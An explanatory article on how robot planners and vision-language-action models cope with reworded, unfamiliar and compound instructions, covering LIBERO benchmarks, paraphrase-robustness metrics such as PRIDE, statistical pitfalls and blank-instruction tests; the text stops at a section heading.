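# How Robot Planners Handle Reworded, Unfamiliar and Compound Instructions

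## What does a robot planner do with an instruction, and what makes an instruction unusual?

A language-conditioned robot planner is a computer system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and an observation of the robot's surroundings, and chooses a goal, a plan or a series of movements that should carry out the instruction. Engineers build such planners so that people can direct a robot without programming it. The observation usually consists of camera images and readings of the robot's joints. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a planner as a policy π(A | o), which assigns probabilities to possible sequences of upcoming actions A, given an input o that combines the images, the instruction and the robot's physical state.

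An instruction describes a goal that the robot's movements should achieve. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, defines a goal predicate as a function g: S → {0,1} that takes a state of the world and returns 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not. For "put the bowl on the stove", the predicate is On(bowl, stove). Longer goals join several conditions, so "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" requires both Open(drawer) and In(bowl, drawer), and the simulation stops once every condition holds. The predicate doesn't specify how the robot should do the task. A plan is a sequence of steps that should make the predicate true, and actions are the movements that execute those steps.

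A goal can still apply in a new building when a plan for the same request does not. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "avoid the red room". The goal can be a short logical formula that means "not in the red room", which holds in any building. A plan might be "north, north, west, west, north, north", which works on only one floor plan.

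### Three designs

Cohen and colleagues arrange existing systems on a spectrum. Systems at one end map language onto a formal notation that people designed by hand, while those at the other use a neural network to map language onto long lists of numbers and then to movement. Three designs along this spectrum matter here, with "put the bowl on the stove" as the example instruction for each.

In the first design, a large language model translates the instruction into a formal goal, and a separate planning program works out how to reach it. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which an engineer lists the kinds of objects, the predicates, and the actions with their effects. Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, give the language model the list of predicates and access to a map in which every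 object has an identifier, so that "Pick up the bag" becomes (HOLDING BAG1). With the kitchen instruction, the model has to find the map entries for the bowl and the stove and write something like (ON BOWL1 STOVE1). The planning program then searches, without the language model, for a sequence of actions that makes this clause true, such as going to the bowl, grasping it, going to the stove and releasing it. The approach is in current use, and Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, compare six language models on the translation step.

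In the second design, a language model chooses from a fixed list of trained skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the bowl" or "go to the stove". The model rates how well each label would serve as the next step in carrying out the instruction. The robot executes the highest-rated skill, the system adds its label to the record, and the model rates the labels again, until "done" gets the highest rating. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, the best-known system of this kind, which also multiplies each rating by the estimated chance that the skill will succeed in the robot's current situation. The kitchen instruction might produce four labels: find the bowl, pick up the bowl, go to the stove, put down the bowl. A person can infer the goal from these labels, even though On(bowl, stove) isn't written anywhere.

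The third design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that maps images and an instruction directly to movements. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, takes a single camera image and a sentence such as "put eggplant into pot" and returns seven numbers that describe a small movement of the gripper, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). A language model normally produces words, so the designers had to treat movements such as "slightly to the left" as if they were words. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes how they did this. For each of the seven numbers, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and the 99th percentile of the training values into 256 equal bins, which replace the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary. After each movement, the network computes the next one from a new camera image, without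 ever writing down a goal such as the bowl being on the stove.

Many real systems combine these designs. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical VLAs in which a high-level model produces an intermediate result, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn across the image, and a low-level model turns it into motion. π0.5, a prominent VLA, uses a single network to generate a short text subtask and then the actions. In such systems, people can inspect part of the goal.

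### Did the planner identify the right goal?

This question applies to all three designs, because the goal predicate comes from the person's request, whether or not the planner has notation for it. With a translator, the check is easy and can happen before the robot moves, because a reader can see that (ON BOWL1 TABLE1) is wrong. With a skill-picking system, an observer reads the labels.

With a VLA, the observer's only evidence of the robot's goal is its behaviour. Suppose a robot that should move the bowl instead heads straight for the wine bottle, lifts it cleanly and sets it on the stove. On another attempt, it grasps the bowl but drops it halfway. Both attempts, or rollouts, end with g = 0, so a count of successes treats them alike. But the first is a planning-level failure, because the robot pursued the wrong goal from the start, while the second is an error in carrying out the right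 one. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reworded instructions, separates the two by comparing the arm's path with the paths of successful attempts. This is weaker evidence than a written goal, because an arm can stray for reasons unrelated to the instruction's wording.

### How the planner got its training, and LIBERO

An instruction is unusual only relative to a planner's training data, and most current VLAs are trained in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on large and varied data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set, which in robotics usually consists of demonstrations of the tasks the robot will do. OpenVLA, for example, is built on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. Researchers combined it with image encoders and trained the result on pictures and text from the Internet, and then, as *OpenVLA* (2024) reports, on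 970,000 robot demonstrations. Anyone who wants to use the model in a particular kitchen will normally fine-tune it again on demonstrations from that kitchen. These are expensive to collect, so this last set tends to be small, and Kim and colleagues warn that the model can become tied to the exact sentences in it.

LIBERO is where researchers most often carry out that last stage. Liu and colleagues built it to study how a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They took sentence patterns such as "Open ..." from written descriptions of everyday human activity, filled them with objects available in the simulator, and so arrived at 130 tasks. For each task they provide 50 demonstrations, which human operators recorded by steering the simulated arm. The tasks fall into four suites:

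- LIBERO-Spatial has 10 tasks, all of which ask for a bowl to go on a plate. Two identical bowls are present, and only their location tells them apart.
- LIBERO-Object has 10 tasks, each with a different object to pick up and place.
- LIBERO-Goal has 10 tasks with the same objects in the same arrangement. Only the goal differs.
- LIBERO-100 has 100 mixed tasks. Liu and colleagues split it into 90 short ones (LIBERO-90), which they intended for pretraining, and 10 long ones (LIBERO-Long), which they kept for later evaluation.

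LIBERO-Goal matters most for questions about language because all ten of its tasks start from the same scene, so the planner can tell which task the person wants only from the instruction.

Kadam and Parsa call LIBERO the most widely reported VLA benchmark and list recent scores of 97.1% to 98.6%. Those scores measure less than they seem to because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the standard test uses the same sentences as training, so a model can treat each sentence as an arbitrary label for its task. An early result from Liu and colleagues also suggested this. Their much smaller networks did no better with a meaningful encoding of the task description than with an encoding of just the task number.

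### Three kinds of novelty

The canonical instruction is the standard wording that the training data or the original benchmark uses. An instruction can differ from it in three ways, which require different abilities.

A paraphrase is a different wording with the same goal predicate. If the canonical instruction is "turn on the stove", "switch on the hob" and "fire up the stove" are paraphrases. The robot should do exactly the same thing for all three.

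An unfamiliar category word names a kind of object that the training data never named. It may be specific (mug), general (container) or functional (something to drink from). LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions use only one name for each object, so the stove is always "stove" and the bowl is always "bowl". To follow a new category word, a planner has to work out which objects in view belong to the category, and there may be several. Kim and colleagues offer "Place the container on the cooktop" as a rewording of "Put the bowl on the stove". Most people would probably understand it that way, but the wine bottle in the LIBERO-Goal scene is also a container.

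A compound request joins several goals or constraints in one instruction, with words such as "and", "then", "unless", "both", "all" or "not". For example, "put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on the stove, but leave the drawer shut" requires the robot to satisfy three conditions, one of them a prohibition. Some compound requests cannot be fully expressed as a goal predicate. "Turn on the stove, then put the bowl on it" ends in the same state whichever step comes first, so a test of the final state cannot show whether the robot followed the order. For such requests, researchers use notations such as linear temporal logic, which can specify that one thing must happen before another or must never happen. Compound instructions can also be familiar to a model. "Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" is one of the ten canonical LIBERO-Goal instructions, and a model trained on it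 may have learned the sentence as a single unit.

The kinds overlap. "Switch on the hob" is a paraphrase, and for a robot whose data contain only "stove" it also has an unfamiliar category word. Whether the new wording changes the goal predicate is a separate question, and the number of changed words is a bad guide to the answer. In "put the bowl on the stove", replacing "stove" with "hob" keeps the goal, but replacing it with "plate" produces a different task, which is also in LIBERO-Goal. Kim and colleagues left plurals out of their paraphrases because "bowls" may mean a different number of objects than "bowl". A good planner changes its behaviour when the goal changes and only then, so a test that mixes both sorts of rewording without labelling them is hard to interpret.

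### From commands to hints

People also vary the form of the whole sentence, which linguists studied long before anyone tried it on robots. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, warning or asking, and directives are speech acts meant to get someone to do something. Craven and Potter, in *Directives*, quote the philosopher John Searle, who counts requests, orders, commands, prayers and pleadings as directives. Craven and Potter prefer a narrower sense, which covers telling someone to do something but not asking them. The broad sense suits robots better, since a household robot should presumably turn on the stove whether it is told or asked to.

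In *Is Sybil there?*, the linguist Ervin-Tripp (1976) sorted American English directives into six types. Her examples, which Craven and Potter reproduce, are ways of asking for a match. Kim and colleagues adapted five of the types to robot instructions and kept the plain imperative as the canonical form.

| Type | Ervin-Tripp's example | Kitchen version from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Gimme a match | Turn on the stove |
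| Need statement | I need a match | I need the stove turned on |
| Embedded imperative | Could you gimme a match? | Could you turn on the stove? |
| Permission directive | May I have a match? | May I have the stove turned on? |
| Question directive | Gotta match? | Is the stove heating up? |
| Hint | The matches are all gone | The stove is still off |

Ervin-Tripp found that speakers choose among these forms based on rank, familiarity, the difficulty of the task and whether the listener might refuse, among other things. A robot that works only with imperatives would therefore fail more often with some people and in some situations than in others.

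She also argued that listeners mostly understand a directive at once, without first working out its literal meaning and reasoning from that. On her account, they hear "Could you turn on the stove?" as a request without first hearing it as a question about ability. The exceptions are some hints and questions that do not mention what the speaker wants. "The stove is still off" mentions the stove and its state but no action, and in another conversation it could be a plain report or reassurance to someone worried about a fire. Whether a hint has the same goal predicate as "turn on the stove" therefore depends on the situation as well as the words. A robot's inaction after such a hint is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than its inaction after "switch on the hob".

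### What "absent from the training data" means

When a robot model's data set is known, a researcher can check whether a word is missing from it. For example, none of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions contains "hob". The same check works for an older kind of translator. In *Enabling human-like task identification from natural conversation*, Pramanick, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on labelled instructions for 11 types of task and passed its output to a PDDL planning program. A researcher could look for a verb in those labelled instructions. When the classifier was unsure, the system asked the user for clarification. Given a request to add some water to the bowl, it first asked whether this was similar to "placing". When the user did not understand, it asked whether to put some water in the bowl.

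A planner built on a web-trained model has no such clear line. "Hob" may be missing from every demonstration in a fine-tuning set, but Llama 2 has very probably processed it many times in British recipes and appliance manuals. Checking this would mean searching the pretraining text, which is enormous and seldom published in full. Even if no demonstration has linked "hob" to a movement, the underlying language model may well treat it as close in meaning to "stove". In a VLA experiment, "unseen" normally means absent from the robot data.

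Even this reading does not apply to a translator like that of Ray and colleagues. They use existing language models without further training, so there are no robot demonstrations from which a word could be missing. An instruction can be compared only with the prompt, the list of predicates and the web text used to train the models, which nobody can search completely. An experimenter can still show that a wording is rare, or that it differs from the examples in the prompt, but not that it never appeared in the model's training data.

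## How is robustness to unusual instructions measured?

To measure how much wording matters, researchers keep the task and scene fixed, reword the instruction, and count the robot's successes. The basic quantity is S_t(l), the success rate on task t under wording l. If a robot turns on the stove in 45 of 50 rollouts when told "turn on the stove", S_t(l) is 90%. The table below gives invented values of S_t(l) for one task and five wordings, with 50 rollouts per wording.

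| Wording | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Turn on the stove (canonical) | 90% |
| Switch on the stove | 96% |
| Switch on the hob | 40% |
| Could you turn on the stove? | 80% |
| The stove is still off | 32% |

Let c be the canonical wording, P the set of paraphrases, and L the set containing c and every paraphrase in P. Researchers can summarise the table in several ways.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
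|---|---|---|
| Average drop | S_t(c) minus the mean of S_t(l) over P | 90 − 62 = 28 points |
| Worst case | Lowest S_t(l) in L | 32% |
| Single-edit swing | Gap between S_t(l) and S_t(l′), where l and l′ are in L and differ by one edit | 96 − 40 = 56 points |
| Oracle headroom | Highest S_t(l) in L, minus S_t(c) | 96 − 90 = 6 points |

The terms "single-edit swing" and "oracle headroom" come from *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), a study of two VLAs, π0 and π0.5. Watts and Cui count a swing only if it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. An edit as small as changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised one success rate by 44 points. The headroom is called "oracle" because only someone who already knew the results could pick the best wording.

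The average drop depends heavily on the mix of paraphrases. Adding ten more hints like "the stove is still off" to the table would increase it, even if the robot stayed the same. The worst case can only fall as testers add wordings, so 32% after five wordings is a very different finding from 32% after five hundred. A single-edit swing helps locate the cause of a failure. "Switch on the stove" and "switch on the hob" differ in one noun, so, sampling error aside, that noun must account for the gap. Oracle headroom separates problems with wording from problems with dexterity, because a robot that reaches 96% under at least one wording is physically able to do the task that often.

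None of these measures can show that a robot understands its instructions. If its average performance doesn't drop when instructions are paraphrased, the robot may have understood every paraphrase or ignored them all. Researchers use blank or nonsense instructions as controls to distinguish the two cases.

### PRIDE: giving harder paraphrases more weight

An ordinary success rate gives equal weight to success on "carefully turn on the stove" and "is the range hot yet?" Kim and colleagues devised a score called PRIDE, the Paraphrase Robustness Index in Robotic Instructional DEviation, which gives more credit for success on wordings further from the canonical one. PRIDE combines two measures of sentence similarity.

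Keyword similarity, S_K, compares content words, which are the words for actions and objects. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 for words with similar uses. For each content word o_i in the original, the method finds the most similar content word p_j in the paraphrase, and then averages over the n words of the original:

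S_K = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(e(o_i), e(p_j))

Structural similarity, S_T, compares grammar. A parsing program turns each sentence into a dependency tree, in which every word is a node attached to the word it depends on. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other. The trees carry parts of speech and grammatical relations instead of the words themselves, so exchanging one noun for another should cost nothing. Dividing by the total number of nodes corrects for sentence length:

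S_T = 1 − TED / (|T_O| + |T_P|)

Here |T_O| and |T_P| are the numbers of nodes in the trees of the original and the paraphrase. The paraphrase distance then combines both similarities, with a weight a that Kim and colleagues set to 0.5 by default:

PD = 1 − (a·S_K + (1 − a)·S_T)

"Carefully turn on the stove" is a paraphrase of "turn on the stove" that keeps every content word, so S_K = 1. Adding "carefully" doesn't lower S_K, because the average covers only the original's words. The trees have four and five nodes, and one insertion turns the smaller into the larger, so S_T = 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. PD is therefore about 0.06, which matches the value Kim and colleagues report. For "turn on the range", they report 1 − S_K = 0.34 and 1 − S_T = 0.38, which gives a PD of 0.36. "Is the range hot yet?" has a PD of 0.65.

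The structural distance for "turn on the range" looks wrong, since the sentence has the same grammar as the original. Paraphrases that only replace the object with a common synonym have an average structural distance of 0.05. The parser probably treated "on the range" as a location, as in "sit on the chair". Averaging over many paraphrases will reduce the effect of such errors, but the PD of a single sentence may be unreliable. PD also doesn't measure whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Turn off the stove" would probably get a small PD, so the score is meaningful only for pairs already checked for equivalent meaning.

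For one paraphrase, the PRIDE score equals PD if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the official formula for a whole test set, where y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

PRIDE = 100 × Σ y_i·PD_i / Σ PD_i

The denominator is the score a robot would get by succeeding every time, so a perfect robot scores 100 on any set of paraphrases.

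Suppose a test set contains just the three paraphrases above, whose distances add up to 1.07. A robot that succeeds on "carefully turn on the stove" and "turn on the range" has a success rate of 67% and a PRIDE score of 0.42/1.07, or 39. A robot that fails only on "carefully turn on the stove" also has a success rate of 67%, but its PRIDE score is 94. A PRIDE score well below the success rate therefore means that the robot succeeds mostly on easy paraphrases. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a small model called VLA-Adapter had a success rate of 46.3% and a PRIDE score of 36.1, a relative shortfall of 22%, while the shortfall for π0.5 was 8%.

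PRIDE weights wordings by their distance from the original, but a user would care more about how common they are. In the example, the second robot loses only six points for failing on "carefully turn on the stove", though people may well say such things more often than "is the range hot yet?".

More distant paraphrases tended to be harder for the models Kim and colleagues tested. They grouped paraphrases by type and compared each group's average distance with its success rate, finding a correlation between −0.67 and −0.88 for all seven models. METEOR, a similarity measure from machine translation, did worse than PD in one of their comparisons. It gave the same distance of 0.01 to "carefully open the middle drawer of the cabinet" and "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer", although their success rates were 90.8% and 80.2%. PD gave them distances of 0.03 and 0.25. The choice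 of a can also change how models rank. X-VLA scores below one version of OpenVLA-OFT at the default setting but above it once a reaches 0.9, where distance depends almost entirely on keywords.

### Scoring the goal instead of the outcome

A robot's success rate depends on both how well it understands instructions and how well it physically carries them out. When a planner writes out its goal, researchers can score understanding separately by comparing that goal with a reference goal written by a person.

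The simplest comparison is an exact match between the two texts, but this rejects some correct answers. For example, `(and (not (open top)) (not (open middle)))` and `(not (or (open top) (open middle)))` are both correct translations of "leave both drawers shut", even though their texts differ.

A test of logical equivalence accepts both. Two goals are equivalent if no state of the world makes one true and the other false. A program called a satisfiability solver can search for such a state by checking whether exactly one of the two goals can be true. If it finds one, that state is a concrete example of what the planner got wrong. The same method works for a request about "all the bowls", because a scene contains a finite number of bowls and the goal can name each one. For goals in linear temporal logic, the program searches for a sequence of states instead. If the person wanted the stove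 on before the bowl went on it, but the planner wrote only that both should happen eventually, a sequence in which the bowl goes first reveals the error.

Logical equivalence can also be too strict. One planner might output (ON BOWL1 STOVE1), while another adds that the gripper is not holding the bowl. These goals are not logically equivalent, but if the rules of the simulated kitchen never allow a bowl to be on the stove and in the gripper at once, the extra clause changes nothing. A fair comparison of the goals therefore has to include those rules.

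A goal score can also show mistakes that a success rate misses, because a planner may get the goal wrong and succeed by luck. If someone says "put the bowl on the stove, but leave the drawer shut" and the planner leaves the drawer out of the goal, the robot will probably never touch the drawer, and the final state will still satisfy the request.

A VLA has no written goal to compare, so Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path instead. For each task, they took a model's successful attempts, reduced each path to 50 points in space, and averaged them into a reference path. They then measured how far every attempt was from this reference with dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths even if the robot moved along them at different speeds. The largest distance among the successful attempts became the threshold. They classified failures within the threshold as execution errors and failures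 beyond it as planning-level failures.

The exact threshold made little difference. Replacing the maximum with the 90th percentile of the successful distances raised π0.5's planning-level failures from 26.2% to 28.3% of all attempts. However, the method relies on a peculiarity of LIBERO-Goal, whose demonstrations follow a single route for each task. If a robot in a real kitchen took an unusual route towards the right object and then dropped it, the method would count the failure as a misunderstanding. It would probably classify a robot that froze at the start the same way. Comparing each failed path with the reference paths of the other nine tasks would provide better evidence, since it could show which wrong goal the robot was pursuing.

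### Where test instructions come from

A person can phrase a request in many ways, and every measure above depends on which phrasings the tester tries. One approach is to make small, deliberate changes to an ordinary test case. Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2025), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, call the result a contrast set. They tested contrast sets on a simulated manipulation task and on a physical robot that navigates by following instructions. Trials on physical robots are slow, so evaluations often cover only a few instructions and scenes, and Anwar and colleagues studied how the experimenter's effort affects the resulting estimate of performance. They recommend contrast sets as more informative than a small random sample of test cases.

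Suppose a robot in a kitchen correctly puts a bowl on the stove. The tester then takes the bowl off the stove, leaves everything else in place, and asks the robot to put the bowl on the plate. If the robot puts it on the stove again, its earlier success did not depend on the destination in the instruction. Testing two unrelated tasks would not have revealed this. However, because the test cases are variations on a few original instructions, their combined success rate is a poor estimate of how the robot would do on requests in general.

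Another approach, called embodied red teaming, is to search automatically for instructions that make robot policies fail. Karnik and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Watts and Cui describe it as using a vision-language model for the search. The term "red teaming" comes from security, where a friendly team plays the attacker to find weaknesses.

Watts and Cui's own search for the best wording shows how such a loop can work. A vision-language model writes 16 rephrasings of a task, and the robot attempts each of them several times in simulation. The model then receives all the scores so far and writes 16 more, for three rounds in total. A red-teaming search would instead keep the instructions with the worst results. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but not how often users would run into it. It is also likely to find instructions that are ambiguous or ask for something else,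 since robots tend to fail on those too.

Testers can also ask people to word the instructions themselves. Watts and Cui showed volunteers a video of a robot completing each of twelve tasks and asked how they would request the task from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. The volunteers never saw the canonical instruction, so they had to choose their own words. The 37 responses, from people aged 11 to 85, yielded 392 phrases, 363 of them unique, and Watts and Cui kept the typing errors. The volunteers were acquaintances of Watts and Cui, so the sample is not representative of the public.

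They then compared these phrases with two sets written by a vision-language model, one imitating natural requests and the other deliberately convoluted. The robot model was a π0 already trained on rephrased instructions. It succeeded 36.1% of the time with canonical instructions, 26.0% with the vision-language model's natural phrases, 24.5% with the convoluted ones and 23.0% with the phrases from people. So ordinary requests from people were about as hard for this robot as phrases designed to be difficult. The canonical figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only twelve phrases.

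A reported drop in success under rewording means little unless the test set is named, because results can differ widely even between two sets of paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested the same models on LIBERO-Para and on the language portion of LIBERO-Plus, another modified version of LIBERO. The average success rate was 70.87% on LIBERO-Para and 84.34% on LIBERO-Plus. The gap ranged from 8.85 to 18.57 points across models, so subtracting a constant would not make the scores comparable.

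### How much could be chance?

If a robot's true success rate is p, its measured rate over n independent rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 50% and n = 50, this is about 7 points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 36% and 64%. The difference between two such rates has a wider margin of error, about 20 points either way. In the invented table, the 56-point swing is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the 6-point headroom, which comes from 48 successes against 45.

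Researchers can reduce this noise by testing both wordings on identical scenes. Suppose the robot succeeds under both wordings in 30 of 50 scenes and fails under both in 5. In 13 scenes it succeeds only with wording A, and in 2 only with wording B. McNemar's test uses only the 15 scenes where the results differ. If the wordings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* uses this test and fixes the starting state and random seeds for each pair. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) also pairs each rollout of a paraphrased instruction with a rollout of the canonical one.

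Large numbers of rollouts can make results look more precise than they are. Kim and colleagues ran each of LIBERO-Para's 4,092 paraphrases five times, for more than 20,000 rollouts per model, but all of the paraphrases come from ten tasks. A model that cannot connect "range" with the stove will fail on many of them for the same reason, so these failures are not independent. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* therefore calculates some of its uncertainty ranges by resampling whole tasks. When Watts and Cui test whether rewriting instructions improves a robot's success rate, they treat each original instruction as a single data point, no matter how many times the robot attempts it, but their tests of single-edit swings count every rollout separately.

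Studies that report the same metric also differ in procedure. *CoBoVLA* (2026) runs each LIBERO-Para paraphrase once and compares its results with earlier ones that average five runs. This should have little effect on the overall success rate across 4,092 paraphrases. It matters more for individual paraphrases, because a single run can only give a rate of 0% or 100%.

When many pairs of wordings are tested, some swings will look significant by chance. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs for π0.5 and counted a swing as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. They did not correct for the number of pairs, and they note that chance alone should therefore yield about 21 significant results. They also required a gap of at least 18 points, which removes some of these. Among tasks from the model's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs passed, far more than chance can explain. Among other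 tasks, only 5% passed, which is about what chance could produce, so those swings are weak evidence. The standard Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% threshold by 426. Watts and Cui found a change from 100% to 2%, over 50 rollouts each, after replacing "stove" with "hot plate", and this would still pass easily.

The worst case and the oracle headroom are especially prone to error because each takes the most extreme of many noisy results. If 48 wordings all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested in 36 rollouts, the best will typically score close to 70% by luck, which would look like nearly 20 points of headroom. To avoid this error, Watts and Cui chose the best wording for π0 on 18 arrangements of the scene and then measured it again, including on six arrangements they had not used to choose it. The headroom on those six was the same, so luck in the selection does not explain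 it.

### Does the paraphrase still ask for the same thing?

If a paraphrase changes the goal, a robot that follows it correctly will be marked as failing. Kim and colleagues generated their paraphrases with a language model and used the same model, with a different prompt, to reject bad ones. They instructed it to reject words that could refer to something else in the scene, such as "dish", which could mean the plate or the bowl.

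They also asked 15 people to judge a random sample of 205 paraphrases. Each person saw the original instruction beside the paraphrase and decided whether both would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene. A majority approved 204 of the paraphrases, and at least 12 of the 15 people approved 183 (89%). Most of the disagreement concerned hints and other indirect forms.

This check is more lenient than it sounds, because the judges already knew the original instruction. For example, one paraphrase of "put the cream cheese in the bowl" is "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?". Its meaning is clear enough beside the original, but someone who saw only the question and the scene might simply answer yes. A harder test would hide the original and ask people to choose the intended task from the ten in LIBERO-Goal. If people often chose wrongly, the robot's failures on the same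 sentences would be weak evidence about its abilities.

Watts and Cui checked by hand each set of wordings that produced a significant difference in success rate. For π0.5, they removed eight of 23 sets because a general noun such as "bottle" or "stand" could refer to several objects in the scene. They removed a set only when the ambiguous wording had the lower success rate, since ambiguity could not explain a higher one. The check removed about a third of the apparent effects, which suggests that a test without it could considerably overstate a robot's sensitivity to wording.

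### When a model judges the robot

A simulator can evaluate the goal predicate directly because it records where every object is. Outside a simulator, someone has to watch the robot or its video. Researchers increasingly use vision-language models for this instead, giving them the video and the instruction and getting back a score for progress or success. These scores can also serve as rewards for training a robot by trial and error.

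The judge reads the instruction too, so rewording can affect its score even if the robot's behaviour stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured this effect with 2,390 recordings of real robots. Each recording is labelled with the robot's true progress and has about nine verified paraphrases of its instruction, 21,673 in total. The paraphrases change the words, the grammar, or whether the instruction describes the action or the goal. Since the recording is fixed, any change in the score must come from the judge.

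Rewording the instruction substantially changed many models' scores and could change a verdict from failure to success. Scores became less stable as paraphrases moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced this instability. Models trained specifically to score robot behaviour were much more stable than general ones. *D&A* (2026) uses a similar design on a smaller scale, with 14 tasks, four recordings of each task and ten wordings per task, or 560 judgements per model.

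These findings affect any experiment that uses such a judge to measure S_t(l). If the judge receives the same reworded instruction as the robot, a drop in the success rate may come from the robot, the judge or both. Giving the judge the canonical instruction every time rules out rewording as a cause of the judge's errors, although the judge can still be wrong for other reasons.

A judge's scores can also stay stable under rewording even if it doesn't use the important words. *CriticHack* (2026) took recordings of a robot that was supposed to open a particular drawer and had Robometer, a specialised reward model, rescore them with altered instructions. All the scores collapsed when the new instruction was unrelated, so the instruction had some influence. But when it named a different drawer, the scores rose for robots that had opened the drawer originally requested. RoboReward-8B, another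 specialised model, also failed to penalise the wrong drawer. Under the instruction "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to robots that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

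## When is a robot unaffected by rewording only because it ignores the words?

A robot whose success rate holds steady under paraphrase may have understood every wording or ignored them all. To find out which, a tester has to keep the scene the same, change what the instruction asks for, and see whether the robot does the new task. A robot can pass or fail both this test and an ordinary paraphrase test, so there are four possible results.

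| | Robot does the new task when the goal changes | Robot doesn't do the new task when the goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Success holds under paraphrase | It follows the meaning, at least for the wordings tested | It ignores the words |
| Success falls under paraphrase | It recognises the trained sentences but not other wordings of them | The words disturb its movements without directing them |

A paraphrase test alone can determine a robot's row in this table but not its column. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* includes a small test that determines both. For each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and ten starting states, the robot receives the canonical instruction, a paraphrase, and the instruction for a different task, always in the same scene. Many studies run only part of this design, so much of the evidence comes from combining separate experiments on the same models.

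### Removing the words

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" and with "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm moved almost exactly as before and grasped the salad dressing. They then restored the real instruction and put alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood.

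The two tests with altered objects depend on vision as much as language. A robot that compared the words with the picture would have found no salad dressing, but it is hard to say what it should have done next, because LIBERO's demonstrations never show a robot declining a request. All of these tests are also illustrations on a single task, with no success rates. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later and much larger benchmark, describes similar behaviour and cautions that such behaviour does not prove memorisation.

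Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including new camera positions, lighting and wording. Rewording lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest loss of the seven. They considered three explanations for this puzzling result: the models might generalise well across language, pick out a few keywords, or get the task from the picture. They thought keyword matching was unlikely, because some of their rewrites replaced the keywords and did little harm. So they gave OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning method, an empty instruction, and its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed.

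An average loss of 25 points is still large, and the original OpenVLA lost 49.7. The suspicion that a model ignores the words is strongest for those that lost little, such as OpenVLA-OFT, which lost only 15.6 points.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the blank-instruction test on three models and all four usual LIBERO suites. The table gives success rates in percent.

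| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Blank | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Blank | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT does as well on LIBERO-Object as it does with one, but its performance collapses on LIBERO-Goal. Fei and colleagues had reported a serious loss for this model only on LIBERO-Long. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but simple arithmetic predicts the collapse on LIBERO-Goal. Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap* that if k tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one scene, so the ceiling is 10%. OpenVLA-OFT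 and π0.5 score almost exactly that, as they would if they carried out one of the ten tasks competently every time.

How much a model relies on its instructions depends on the task. π0.5 completes 98.0% of its attempts on LIBERO-Goal with normal instructions, a rate it could not reach without using the words. In LIBERO-Object scenes, it succeeds more than half the time with no instructions.

The results for π0 are harder to interpret. It might rely on its instructions much more than the other two models do. But a blank instruction is also unlike anything in its fine-tuning data, and unfamiliar input can disrupt a network's output even if the network makes no sensible use of normal instructions. High success without instructions is good evidence that a robot didn't need them, but low success is only weak evidence that it understands them.

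### Why the picture can be enough

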